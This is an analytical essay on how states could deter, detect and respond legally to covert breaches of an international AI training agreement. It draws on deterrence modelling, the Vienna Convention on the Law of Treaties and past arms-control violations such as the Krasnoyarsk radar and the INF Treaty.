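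Reciprocity fails altogether if a successful breakout leaves no later rounds. In Gan's one-time game, for example, nobody can punish or reverse a successful breakout. To add such a breakout to the suspension model, suppose that one quarter of cheating without an alarm gives A a permanent lead, worth W in total from the next quarter on. If an alarm sounds, B stops the attempt and the suspension begins as before.

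If alarms led to no suspensions, A would comply as long as W was below 50, the value of unbroken cooperation. The threat of suspension lowers that limit to about 47 for a suspension of four quarters, 41 for twenty and 31 for a permanent one. This is because A is punished only for failed attempts, while false alarms reduce the value of cooperation even when A complies, so A has less to give up by winning. With these numbers, permanent suspension deters a breakout better than no suspension only if false alarms occur less than about once in 50 years. B would do better to reduce W, using hedges and safety margins that make a lead less useful to A.

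A's leaders may also expect the agreement to end soon whatever they do. A government could plausibly think this if it expects AI to transform the balance of power within a few years. If A's leaders see a 10 per cent chance each quarter that an election or a technical surprise will end the agreement, even a permanent suspension would deter gains only up to about 1.2, instead of 4.5, in the original model with ordinary one-time gains.

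### Breaches that reciprocity can handle

Most breaches of an AI agreement would fall short of a breakout. Country A might refuse an inspection, declare a shipment of chips three months late or let a company exceed a reporting threshold. Such breaches bring small gains, both sides can undo them, and the two countries will still be dealing with each other a year later.

Some of them also leave little doubt about what happened. For example, A cannot refuse an inspection in secret. If B is practically certain to notice a breach and never has a false alarm, suspending cooperation for a single quarter deters gains up to 0.98, nearly six times as much as with the noisy alarms in the table. B could therefore deter such breaches with a mild response. But if B refused A's next inspection in return, both would have less evidence just when they needed more. To the extent treaty law allows, B could instead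 withhold its contribution to joint safety research, which would do less harm to monitoring.

Reciprocity can also deter a large covert project if B can catch it early. Suppose A's project needs four quarters to produce anything useful, and A loses everything if an alarm sounds before then. With four-quarter suspensions, the finished project would have to be worth more than about 4.9 to tempt A, whereas four separate one-quarter breaches would tempt it if they were worth a little over 2.5 in total. The long project is easier to deter because A has to escape detection four times before it gains anything. This advantage disappears if A can keep its early results, which is likely when those results are ideas.

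The parties can also write rules that are easier to check. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the amount of oil that tankers discharged at sea, but Downs and colleagues report that discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit, or more. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can see in port, and allowed port authorities to detain ships without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo.

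A rule that all large clusters must be in monitored buildings has the same advantage over a rule about what people may compute. If inspectors find 2,000 AI chips in an undeclared warehouse, A has broken the rule regardless of what the chips were doing, and B can respond without first proving that anyone trained a model.

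## What a breach does to a treaty in law

When inspectors find undeclared chips in A's warehouse, the treaty stays in force and B must still comply with it. The main rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 42, a party can end, leave or suspend a treaty only through the treaty's own provisions or on a ground that the Convention recognises. A serious breach is one such ground, but another party has to invoke it, which it can't do if it hasn't noticed the breach.

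The United Nations convention has 119 parties, but the United States signed it without ratifying it, so it would not apply directly to a treaty between the United States and China. Many of its rules would still bind both countries as customary law, which consists of practices that states have long treated as legally required. In *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), a dispute over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice found that the convention's articles on ending or suspending a treaty because of breach, impossibility of performance or changed circumstances reflect custom in many respects.

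### Promises that are not treaties

The Convention applies to written agreements between states that are "governed by international law". An agreement with any title, even "joint statement", can be a treaty if the governments meant it to bind them legally. If they meant it only as a political commitment, the Convention's rules on breach do not apply. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI does not appear in any written statement, so it falls outside the Convention whatever the two presidents intended.

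If A breaks a political commitment, it does nothing unlawful, so B cannot claim compensation or use A's conduct to excuse breaking its own legal obligations. But B can drop the commitment immediately, without giving notice or proving anything. This is useful when a delay of weeks may matter, though A can leave just as easily.

### Material breach

Article 60 gives the other parties rights only if the breach is material. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without a legal basis or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". A's hillside run clearly qualifies, because it breaks the central promise of the pause. Refusing an inspection probably qualifies too if the treaty depends on inspections.

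The word "essential" describes the provision violated, not the size of the violation. Read literally, Article 60 would let B end the treaty because a ministry in A forgot to register 20 chips, if registration was an essential duty. The parties can avoid this by defining material breach in the treaty, since Article 60 allows a treaty to have its own provisions on breach.

In a treaty with two parties, a material breach by A entitles B to end the treaty or to suspend all or part of it. Partial suspension could be valuable in an AI agreement. B could suspend the ceiling on training but keep the inspections, the chip register and the channel for reporting incidents, so that both sides would still have evidence about each other during the dispute.

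A state that suspends a treaty must not do anything during the suspension that would prevent the treaty from coming back into force. This rule is hard to apply to AI. If B trains a powerful model in that period, it can later delete the model, but its researchers will remember what they learned. The Convention does not settle whether training the model would break this rule.

Article 60 also requires a real breach. Under the cartel-style rule described earlier, an alarm triggers a temporary suspension even when both sides believe nobody has cheated. Article 60 gives no right to suspend the treaty in that case, so the parties would have to write the rule into the treaty, which Article 57 allows.

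### When there are more than two parties

In a treaty with many parties, a material breach by A gives the others these options:

- If they all agree, they can suspend or end the treaty, either in their relations with A or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and A.
- Any party can suspend its own obligations to everyone, if a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party" under a treaty of that kind.

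The other parties may not agree unanimously if one of them is an ally of A. Suspending the treaty only towards A does little for B, because training a large model would also break B's obligations to country C, which has done nothing wrong. B therefore needs the right to suspend its obligations to every party.

Lawyers usually illustrate that right with disarmament treaties. If five states give up a weapon and one secretly rebuilds it, the other four are exposed. None of them can rearm against the cheat while staying disarmed towards the rest.

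A cap on frontier training has much the same character. Each party holds back because the others do, and in Gan's payoffs a party does worst when it pauses while a rival advances. The wording also describes a kind of treaty, so B would not have to show that this particular run had already changed the balance of power.

A could argue that the rule does not apply because B's restraint still serves the treaty's purpose and B's position has not changed enough. The parties might have adopted the cap mainly to avoid losing control of AI, and one covert project does not remove that reason for restraint. In Gan's figures, catastrophe is twice as likely if both countries advance as if only one does. The rule fits other duties, such as sharing safety research, less well, because B can usually keep performing them after A cheats.

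An AI cap probably qualifies anyway, because a secret lead would leave every other party less secure. The drafters could remove the doubt by stating in the treaty that the rule applies. But the rule permits only suspension. If every innocent party used it, the treaty would stay in force but legally bind only the party already violating it.

The Convention also has an exception for provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people, such as bans on reprisals against prisoners. A state cannot suspend these in response to another state's breach. A limit on AI training is much closer to arms control than to the rules this exception was written for, though supporters of an AI treaty might argue that the exception should apply because the treaty protects everyone alive.

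### A breach hidden for ten years

Suppose A starts its run in the first year of the treaty and B learns of it in the tenth. By then B has kept its laboratories idle for years and declared at every review that the treaty is working. A might argue that B accepted the situation long ago.

This argument fails under Article 45 of the United Nations convention. A state can lose its right to invoke a breach by expressly agreeing that the treaty remains in force, or by conduct that amounts to acquiescence, but only "after becoming aware of the facts". What B said and did before it knew of the breach therefore does not count against it. Article 60 sets no time limit, so B can invoke the breach in year ten much as it could have in year one.

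B probably keeps its rights even if it missed the breach through carelessness. Under Article 48, a state cannot escape a treaty because of its own mistake if the circumstances should have alerted it. Article 45 has no such wording and requires actual awareness, so B should not lose its rights because it had power readings that a better analyst would have understood. It is less clear what happens if B's government was 90 per cent sure and chose not to look further.

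B may have another ground if A lied about its chips during the negotiations. Under Article 49, a state can treat its consent to a treaty as invalid if another negotiating state tricked it into agreeing. Ending a treaty for breach releases the parties only from then on, whereas the provisions of a treaty that proves invalid have no legal force.

### A government that knew and said nothing

Now suppose that B's intelligence service was certain of the run in year two, but B's leaders kept quiet for eight years to protect their source. If they signed a declaration in year three that the treaty remained in operation, B lost the right to end or suspend it over that run. The yearly renewals suggested earlier protect B from a breach it has not noticed, but if B renews after learning of a breach, it can lose the right to end or suspend the treaty in response.

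Silence alone is harder to judge, because the Convention does not specify how long B can stay silent before it "must by reason of its conduct be considered as having acquiesced". Article 65 helps B a little, since a state that never gave notice of a breach can still raise it when the other side demands performance or accuses that state of a violation, unless it has already lost the right under Article 45.

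Article 45 would remove only B's right to end or suspend the treaty, so it would not make A's project lawful. A larger run in year nine would also be a new fact, which B's earlier silence arguably would not cover. A would have trouble using the article, because it would have to show what B's spies knew, and it could hardly argue that B had accepted the project while itself denying that the project existed.

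B could protect itself by sending A a confidential note that reserved its rights, but A would then learn that B knew about the breach. The parties would do better to agree at the start that silence and routine renewals waive no rights. Every government could then attend a review without revealing what it knew or losing the right to act on it later.

### Giving notice

Even with a clear case, B cannot simply stop complying. Articles 65 to 67 require it to notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why. It must then wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If nobody objects, B carries out its decision through a formal document from its head of state, head of government or foreign minister, or someone authorized to act for them. B can revoke the notice at any time before it takes effect, so A still has a reason to back down.

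If A objects, the parties must look for a settlement by peaceful means, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. After 12 months without a solution, either side can ask the UN Secretary-General to start a conciliation procedure, which ends in non-binding recommendations.

These periods are long compared with the response window. In the hillside example, B has four months left to respond when it receives its first evidence. If B gave three months' notice that day, it would have one month left after the notice period. An objection from A could prolong the dispute by more than a year.

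B would plead special urgency, and a breakout in progress is about as urgent as a treaty dispute can be. But the Convention does not define urgency, and A would deny that there was a breakout. An AI treaty should therefore have its own timetable, with a few days for an explanation or an inspection and a right to suspend if neither resolves the matter. It should also specify how much evidence B must show. The Convention requires B to give its reasons in the notice, which B could do without naming a source, but a conciliator would want to see more.

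### Countermeasures

B may be able to act sooner through countermeasures. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break B's obligations to A, but which the law excuses because A broke the law first. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) excuses countermeasures in Article 22 and limits them in Articles 49 to 54. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts, and its articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2001.

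B's countermeasures must aim to make A stop the breach and repair the harm. The International Law Commission (2001) stresses in a draft commentary on the articles that countermeasures are an inducement, not a punishment. If A has closed the hall but refuses to make reparation, B may still use countermeasures. Once A has done both, B must resume performing its obligations.

Before taking countermeasures, B must demand that A comply and must offer to negotiate. In urgent cases, B can take the steps needed to preserve its rights before offering to negotiate, but it must still demand that A comply. B must suspend its countermeasures if A's breach has ended and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides.

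Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury, taking into account how serious the breach was and which rights were at stake. They need not mirror the breach. When France refused to let an American airline change aircraft in London on flights from the west coast, the United States suspended all Air France flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal that arbitrated the air services dispute accepted this as proportionate.

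This legal test can conflict with what deterrence requires. In the suspension model, each penalty had to be several times larger than A's gain from cheating, because A often escaped detection. But proportionality is measured against B's injury, and a low chance of catching A does not obviously justify a harsher response. If the parties want penalties that large, they should agree on them in the treaty, since the Commission's rules give way to special rules that states adopt.

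B must, as far as possible, choose countermeasures that let it resume its obligations later. It could freeze A's assets or withhold goods that it owes A under a trade agreement, and later reverse both. A large training run of its own would be harder to justify, because B cannot undo what it learns. In a treaty with many parties, the run would also breach B's obligations to country C, because a countermeasure excuses B only towards A. B would need the right under Article 60 to suspend its obligations to everyone.

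Countermeasures cannot include the threat or use of force forbidden by the UN Charter. They cannot override fundamental human rights, the humanitarian bans on reprisals or other rules from which no state may depart. So B could not bomb the hillside as a countermeasure, and the force that MIRI's draft treaty authorises in some cases would need another legal basis. B must also respect A's diplomats and embassies, and follow any procedure the two states already have for settling the dispute.

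The law is unsettled on whether states that a breach has not injured may also take countermeasures. The International Law Commission left the question open, calling the practice controversial and "embryonic". The question matters less for an AI cap, because each party could plausibly claim that a covert project had injured it.

### How the legal responses differ

B can also respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as recalling an ambassador or ending voluntary aid. It can leave through a withdrawal clause if the treaty has one, as the United States did with the INF Treaty in 2019. If the treaty has no such clause, Article 56 forbids withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, B must give 12 months' notice.

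| Response | What B needs | Effect on B's obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | No legal ground | None |
| Countermeasure | An unlawful act by A, and a demand that A comply | B temporarily fails to perform an obligation to A, which still exists |
| Suspension for breach | A material breach by A | Some or all treaty obligations pause |
| Termination for breach | A material breach by A, and the agreement of all the other parties if there are more than two | The treaty ends |
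| Withdrawal under a clause | Whatever the clause requires | B leaves after the notice period |

B can withdraw without proving a breach, but withdrawal can be slow. Finke proposes four months' notice, which would take all the time B has left in the example, and B would have to comply until the notice period ended.

### Acting on mistaken evidence

If the power near the hillside was feeding a smelter, B's honest belief that A had breached the treaty does not excuse a countermeasure. The International Law Commission says that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril". If A had not broken the law, B broke it by taking the countermeasure and owes A reparation.

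A mistaken suspension has a similar result. If A had not committed a material breach, B had no right to suspend the treaty under Article 60, so it remained in force. Any training run that B started in the meantime was therefore a breach, probably a material one, and A, which had complied throughout, could end the treaty because of it.

In the earlier example, a single alarm left B only 53 per cent sure that A was cheating. If B suspended the treaty on that evidence alone, it would have a 47 per cent chance of becoming the violator. B would do better to start with measures that are lawful even if it is wrong, such as retorsion or a request for an inspection. A treaty clause allowing suspension after an agreed alarm would also protect B, because the suspension would be lawful even if A was innocent.

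### The dams on the Danube

A dispute before the International Court of Justice shows how hard it can be to end a treaty that both sides have broken. In a 1977 treaty, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build two linked systems of dams and locks, at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary, and to share the costs and electricity equally. Work began in 1978. Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros in May 1989 after fierce criticism at home, much of it environmental, and abandoned it that October.

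Czechoslovakia had by then nearly finished much of its own share of the work. In November 1991 it began building a substitute called Variant C, which would divert the river on its own territory. On 19 May 1992 Hungary declared that the treaty would end six days later. In October Czechoslovakia dammed the Danube and diverted 80 to 90 per cent of its water, returning it to the main riverbed downstream. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up.

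The Court found that Hungary had broken the treaty by abandoning its works. Hungary had pleaded necessity, which excuses a state for breaking an obligation if it has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The judges accepted that the environment was an essential interest but found the danger too uncertain. They added that necessity could never end a treaty and could at most leave it dormant until the emergency was over. A state that restarted AI training because it feared a rival's progress would face the same objections.

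Czechoslovakia had also broken the treaty, but only when it diverted the river. The judges held by nine votes to six that building Variant C had been lawful because Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned it. The diversion did not qualify as a countermeasure because taking control of a shared river was out of proportion to Hungary's breach.

Because of this timing, Hungary could not rely on Czechoslovakia's breach to end the treaty. In May 1992 the water was still flowing, so Czechoslovakia had not yet committed a breach. Hungary's own earlier breach, which had led to Variant C, also weakened its position. The Court held by eleven votes to four that the treaty was still in force.

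The distinction between preparing a breach and committing one would matter for AI. If a treaty bans only training above a ceiling, A can fill the hillside with chips and B has no breach to invoke until the run starts. A ban on undeclared clusters would give B a ground for action months earlier. The distinction would also let B prepare its own laboratories while it waited for proof, unless the treaty banned those preparations too.

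### Keeping a treaty that nobody follows

Hungary argued that a treaty between two states cannot survive when both have repudiated it. By the time of the judgment, neither state had fully carried it out for years. The Nagymaros dam had not been built, and there was no longer any point in building it. On this view, the Court was keeping in force a treaty that no longer had any content.

The judges accepted that risk because they thought the alternative was worse. The two countries had carried out much of the treaty at great cost. Letting one of them set it aside because both had broken it would have had "disturbing implications" for the principle that states must keep their treaties. A state that wanted to leave a treaty could break it, provoke the other side into breaking it too, and then declare it terminated. The parties could end the treaty by mutual consent, but Czechoslovakia had never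 agreed to that.

The Court also declined to enforce the treaty's requirement to build the original works, saying that ordering them now would be "altogether out of touch with reality". It told Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate in good faith over how to achieve the treaty's aims with the existing dams. Unless they agreed otherwise, they were to run the system jointly. Each owed the other compensation, though the judges suggested that they could cancel their claims as part of an overall settlement.

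Even under this ruling, B can invoke Article 60 against a secret AI breach by A if the breach is material and B has kept its own promises. Hungary could not properly do so. The risks for B are cheating first and ending the treaty too early.

The remedy would be harder to apply to AI. Hungary first tried to sue alone, but the attempt failed for lack of jurisdiction. The two states agreed to submit the case to the Court in 1993, and the judgment took another four years. Variant C still existed by then and could be shared. A model trained in the hillside would be much harder to put under joint control, because A could hand over one copy and keep another.

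## What happened to arms-control agreements after hidden breaches

Governments have found serious breaches of arms-control agreements many times, and several of those agreements are still in force. The table gives the main dates for seven cases. In the first four, the violator hid what it was doing for years. The last three are included to show what form the response took, and in two of them (New START and Iran) the violator acted largely in the open.

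| Agreement and violator | Breach began | Others suspected it | Proof or admission | What became of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet Union | 1975 | 1979–80 | Defector in 1989, admission in 1992 | In force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, Soviet Union | Around 1980 | 1983 | Admission in 1989 | Lasted until the United States left in 2002 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq | Early 1980s | By 1990 | Inspections in 1991 | In force, with stronger inspections |
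| INF Treaty, Russia | Late 2000s | By 2013 | US finding in 2014, never admitted | Ended in August 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Syria | 2013 | 2014 | International investigation in 2016 | In force; Syria lost its vote in 2021 |
| New START, Russia | 2022–23 | Open | Open | Expired in February 2026 |
| Nuclear deal with Iran | 2019 | Open | Open | UN sanctions returned in September 2025 |

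The starting dates are the least certain, because they come from defectors, inspectors and rival intelligence services.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop, produce or keep biological weapons. Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for inspections, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme.

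Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. Biopreparat and several ministries ran 40 to 50 facilities. At least seven or eight of these were reserve factories that together could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, but an American double agent kept telling Soviet intelligence that it continued in secret. The United States stopped this deception by mid-1971. Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception had not influenced the Soviet decision to cheat. The Soviet documents he obtained do not mention it.

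Suspicion grew after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 68 people according to the National Security Archive. American analysts blamed a military laboratory the following year. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American allies doubted the analysts' conclusion. Dybvik reports in *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (1992) that from 1984 the US government told Congress every year that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Strong evidence came only in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the convention took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain.

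Britain and the United States kept his account to themselves at first. President George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, about five weeks later but did not mention it, because the future of Germany and much else was at stake. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) dates the two countries' formal protest to 14 May 1990. Leitenberg puts it in mid-March, but a Soviet memo to Gorbachev about the programme, dated 15 May, fits Hoffman's date better.

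That memo gave Gorbachev a selective history of the programme, so Soviet officials were misleading their own president as well as foreigners. But Leitenberg writes that Politburo documents leave no doubt that Gorbachev knew of the illegal programme while he denied it to Western leaders. Those leaders and their officials raised it with the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Western experts first visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before.

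The Soviet Union then collapsed, and Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme had existed. In September 1992 the U.S., U.K. and Russian governments issued a joint statement in which Russia said it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and invited foreign experts to a suspect institute. American officials expected to take samples and interview scientists wherever they had concerns. A minister told the UK Parliament that British and American officials visited four sites under the agreement, in October 1993 and January 1994. The talks ended in 1996, and Russia's three main military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders.

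Whether the breach ever ended is still disputed. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) concludes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and has an offensive programme today. Its public evidence includes expensive renovations at a former Soviet virus-weapons centre, which could also serve defensive research. Leitenberg is more cautious, saying that outsiders cannot know what the closed laboratories do. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition of the annual report for offering little evidence for its findings, though some of the evidence is secret.

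The United States never left the Biological Weapons Convention over the Soviet breaches, and it had little reason to. It had given up biological weapons before the convention existed, and it could threaten nuclear retaliation against an attack. Leitenberg found no evidence that Soviet biological weapons could reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. China and the European members of NATO were within range and had more to fear.

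### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles. Each side wanted the other to remain vulnerable to retaliation, so that neither would be tempted to strike first. A large radar can warn of an attack, but one in a country's interior might also guide interceptors. According to NTI's summary, the parties could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outward.

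In 1983 the United States discovered a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood more than 450 miles from the nearest border and pointed northeast, across Soviet territory, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but American officials feared it was part of a forbidden nationwide missile defence.

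American officials correctly judged that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but they probably misread why it was built there. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), by the arms-control scholar Michael Krepon, draws on a memoir by two former Soviet experts. The military needed an early-warning radar to cover the northeast. A legal site in the Arctic had terrible weather and no roads or power, so the defence minister and the General Staff chose a cheaper one inland and prepared a cover story. Country B could make the same mistake over AI if it found an undeclared data centre that Country A had hidden to save money or protect a commercial secret, and mistook it for an attempt to break out of the agreement.

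Soviet officials knew the cover story was weak. Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member, conceded in a December 1986 note, since published by George Washington University, that the radar contradicted the treaty. His government publicly denied this for almost three more years.

The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty and spent five years demanding that the radar come down. It also withheld a new agreement on strategic weapons, which the Soviet Union wanted. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), it said that it could not conclude such an agreement while the radar existed, and that it might declare a material breach. It added that nothing in the review reduced its legal rights, which protected it from the charge that it had accepted the violation by attending the review.

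The Soviet Union agreed to remove the radar only in stages. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that in July 1988 Moscow offered to take it down if the United States promised to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years. Washington refused to give anything in return for compliance that the treaty already required. Gorbachev next proposed to turn the site into an international space research centre. In September 1989 he agreed to remove the radar without conditions, and that October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that it was an open violation. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that demolition had begun in May 1990. The two countries signed START in 1991.

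Several things made this breach easier to repair than the biological one. The radar was 30 storeys high, so American satellites could watch it being built and dismantled. The United States found it before it was working, so the Soviet Union had not yet gained anything from it. Gorbachev also had his own reasons to comply. Shevardnadze said that removing the radar would save the ABM Treaty, open the way to START and give Moscow the right to an answer about American radars in Greenland and England, which Moscow considered illegal.

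The United States also strained the treaty. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of it that would have allowed tests of space-based defences. Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, credits the US Senate more than Soviet protests with defeating that reading. The treaty survived its most serious breach, but the United States withdrew in 2002, twelve years after the demolition began, because it wanted missile defences that the treaty forbade.

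### Iraq's nuclear programme

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969, promising never to make nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material that it declared. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre where the inspectors were checking the declared material and finding it in order.

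By 1990 other governments had good reason to be suspicious. In March, British customs officers seized a shipment to Iraq of parts suitable for nuclear detonators. The scale of Iraq's nuclear programme emerged only after it invaded Kuwait and lost the Gulf War. The UN Security Council then forced it to accept far more intrusive inspections. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment away from a site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted in July that it had been enriching uranium, and inspectors later supervised the destruction of what remained of the programme.

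Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes Iraq as having nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. The inspections were designed to watch declared facilities, and they did not fail at that. A war that Iraq had started for other reasons exposed the undeclared part of the program. Nobody knows whether inspectors would have found it in time without the war.

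Governments kept the NPT and strengthened its inspections. In 1997 they agreed on a model Additional Protocol, under which a state tells the IAEA more and lets inspectors into places where it has declared no nuclear material. The protocol was in force for 142 countries by the end of 2024, according to the U.S. State Department, but it remains voluntary. Baker finds that the system with the protocol has had no known major failure. The older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, but in each case outsiders discovered the programme or the state abandoned it before it produced a weapon. North Korea shows the limits of any such system. It was already violating the NPT when it announced its withdrawal in 2003, and went on to build and test nuclear weapons.

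Iraq's record also helped convince the United States and its allies in 2003 that it was again hiding weapons of mass destruction. They invaded and found no such arsenal. Ford (2025), in *Arms Control Challenges in Strategic Technology Competition*, cites this as proof that analysts can be terribly wrong even when they act in good faith. A government that has caught a rival cheating once will reasonably need less evidence to suspect it again. If A admits to the hillside project and shuts it down, B may still take every later alarm as a sign of a second secret project.

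### The missile behind the end of the INF Treaty

The United States concluded that Russia had developed and deployed a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range banned by the INF Treaty (500 to 5,500 kilometres). *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a press briefing from November 2018, is the fullest public account. According to the briefing, Russia first fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, but over less than 500 kilometres. Each test could pass as legal on its own, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

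American officials began raising the matter with Russia in 2013, about five years after the first tests. They were still reviewing whether the tests were a violation in January 2014, according to the Arms Control Association, and announced that July that the tests had been one. Ford, who worked on arms control in the first Trump administration, explains that such decisions are slow because analysts must infer what happened from fragments that a rival is trying to hide, then compare their conclusions with treaty language that may itself be unclear.

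Russia denied the accusation throughout, and the dispute was not resolved. The treaty's commission for compliance disputes met in November 2016 but made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States did not publicly name the missile until November 2017 and held back most of its evidence for another year, leaving other governments with little they could check in the meantime. Russia also made accusations of its own. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) lists its objections to American armed drones, target missiles used in defence tests, and land-based launchers that Russia said could fire cruise missiles.

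By the time the other members of NATO publicly endorsed the finding in December 2018, Russia had deployed several battalions with the missile. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, Russia followed, and the treaty ended that August.

It is hard to say how much the breach itself contributed to the treaty's end. Krepon offers what he calls a guess, that the Russian General Staff wanted back the missiles Gorbachev had given up in 1987. The Pentagon had grown interested in missiles of the same kind because China, which the treaty did not bind, had built a great many. The breach gave Washington a strong legal and political case for leaving a treaty that some of its officials no longer wanted.

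### Suspending rights, withholding data and restoring sanctions

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up the stockpile it declared. But it left part of its programme undeclared, and its forces kept using chemical weapons. In April 2021 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office there. Syria still had to meet all its obligations, including admitting inspectors, so the penalty did not release it from the rules it had broken. But the penalty was too mild to change its conduct. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) lists Syria among the countries that the United States still judged to be in breach a year later. Cooperation improved only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

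New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. In February 2023, Russia declared that it was suspending the treaty. It promised to respect the limits but stopped sharing data, and it was already refusing inspections. The United States called the suspension "legally invalid", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). As countermeasures, the United States withheld its own data and notifications, as well as visas for Russian inspectors. It stayed within the warhead limits and offered to reverse every countermeasure if Russia complied.

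These measures were careful and, by the American account, lawful, but they did not get Russia to resume its reports. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) could no longer say how many strategic weapons Russia had. Both countries kept some exchanges going. The United States still notified Russia before launching long-range missiles, because a separate 1988 agreement, which the dispute did not affect, requires it.

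New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but *No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' With Russia on Maintaining New START Limits* reports that Washington did not accept, and that a State Department official knew of no informal understanding. The United States told the Conference on Disarmament (2026) that, with China building up its arsenal, a treaty with only one nuclear rival no longer suited it. Just after the expiry, the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* noted that no binding limits on the two arsenals remained and that no talks on new ones were under way.

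In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and the Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran. Under the deal's "snapback" clause, if a participant complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

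The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits openly in 2019. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback clause on 28 August 2025, a few weeks before it was due to lapse, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China denied that this was legal. The sanctions did not bring Iran back within the limits. Russia Matters' *Russia in Review, April 24–May 1, 2026* (2026) records that President Trump was still demanding that Iran give up 11 tons of enriched uranium and stop enriching.

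### Why some agreements lasted and others did not

The military seriousness of a breach does not explain which of these agreements collapsed. Iraq's programme was probably the most dangerous of the seven breaches, and the NPT survived it. Russia's missile threatened Europe but gave Russia no decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed alliance, and the INF Treaty ended. The seriousness of a breach seems to have affected how hard the other parties pressed for a remedy more than whether they stayed in the treaty.

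The benefit the injured party still got from restraint better explains which agreements survived. The United States did not want biological weapons, whatever the Soviet Union was doing. In the 1980s Congress wanted to keep the ABM Treaty, and almost every government still wants other countries to have no nuclear weapons. By contrast, the United States had come to see the ban on intermediate-range missiles as a handicap against China, and it said much the same about New START. It also stayed in the ABM Treaty after finding the Soviet radar, and left later, when it wanted the missile defences the treaty prohibited.

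How easily a breach could be reversed depended on what the violator had built and whether it admitted the violation. A radar is easy to demolish in full view. Inspectors could destroy Iraq's equipment because Iraq had been defeated and had to let them in. Russia could have scrapped its missiles just as visibly, but it denied that they broke the treaty. Biological weapons programs were the hardest to reverse, because scientists kept their knowledge and could use the same laboratories to study vaccines.

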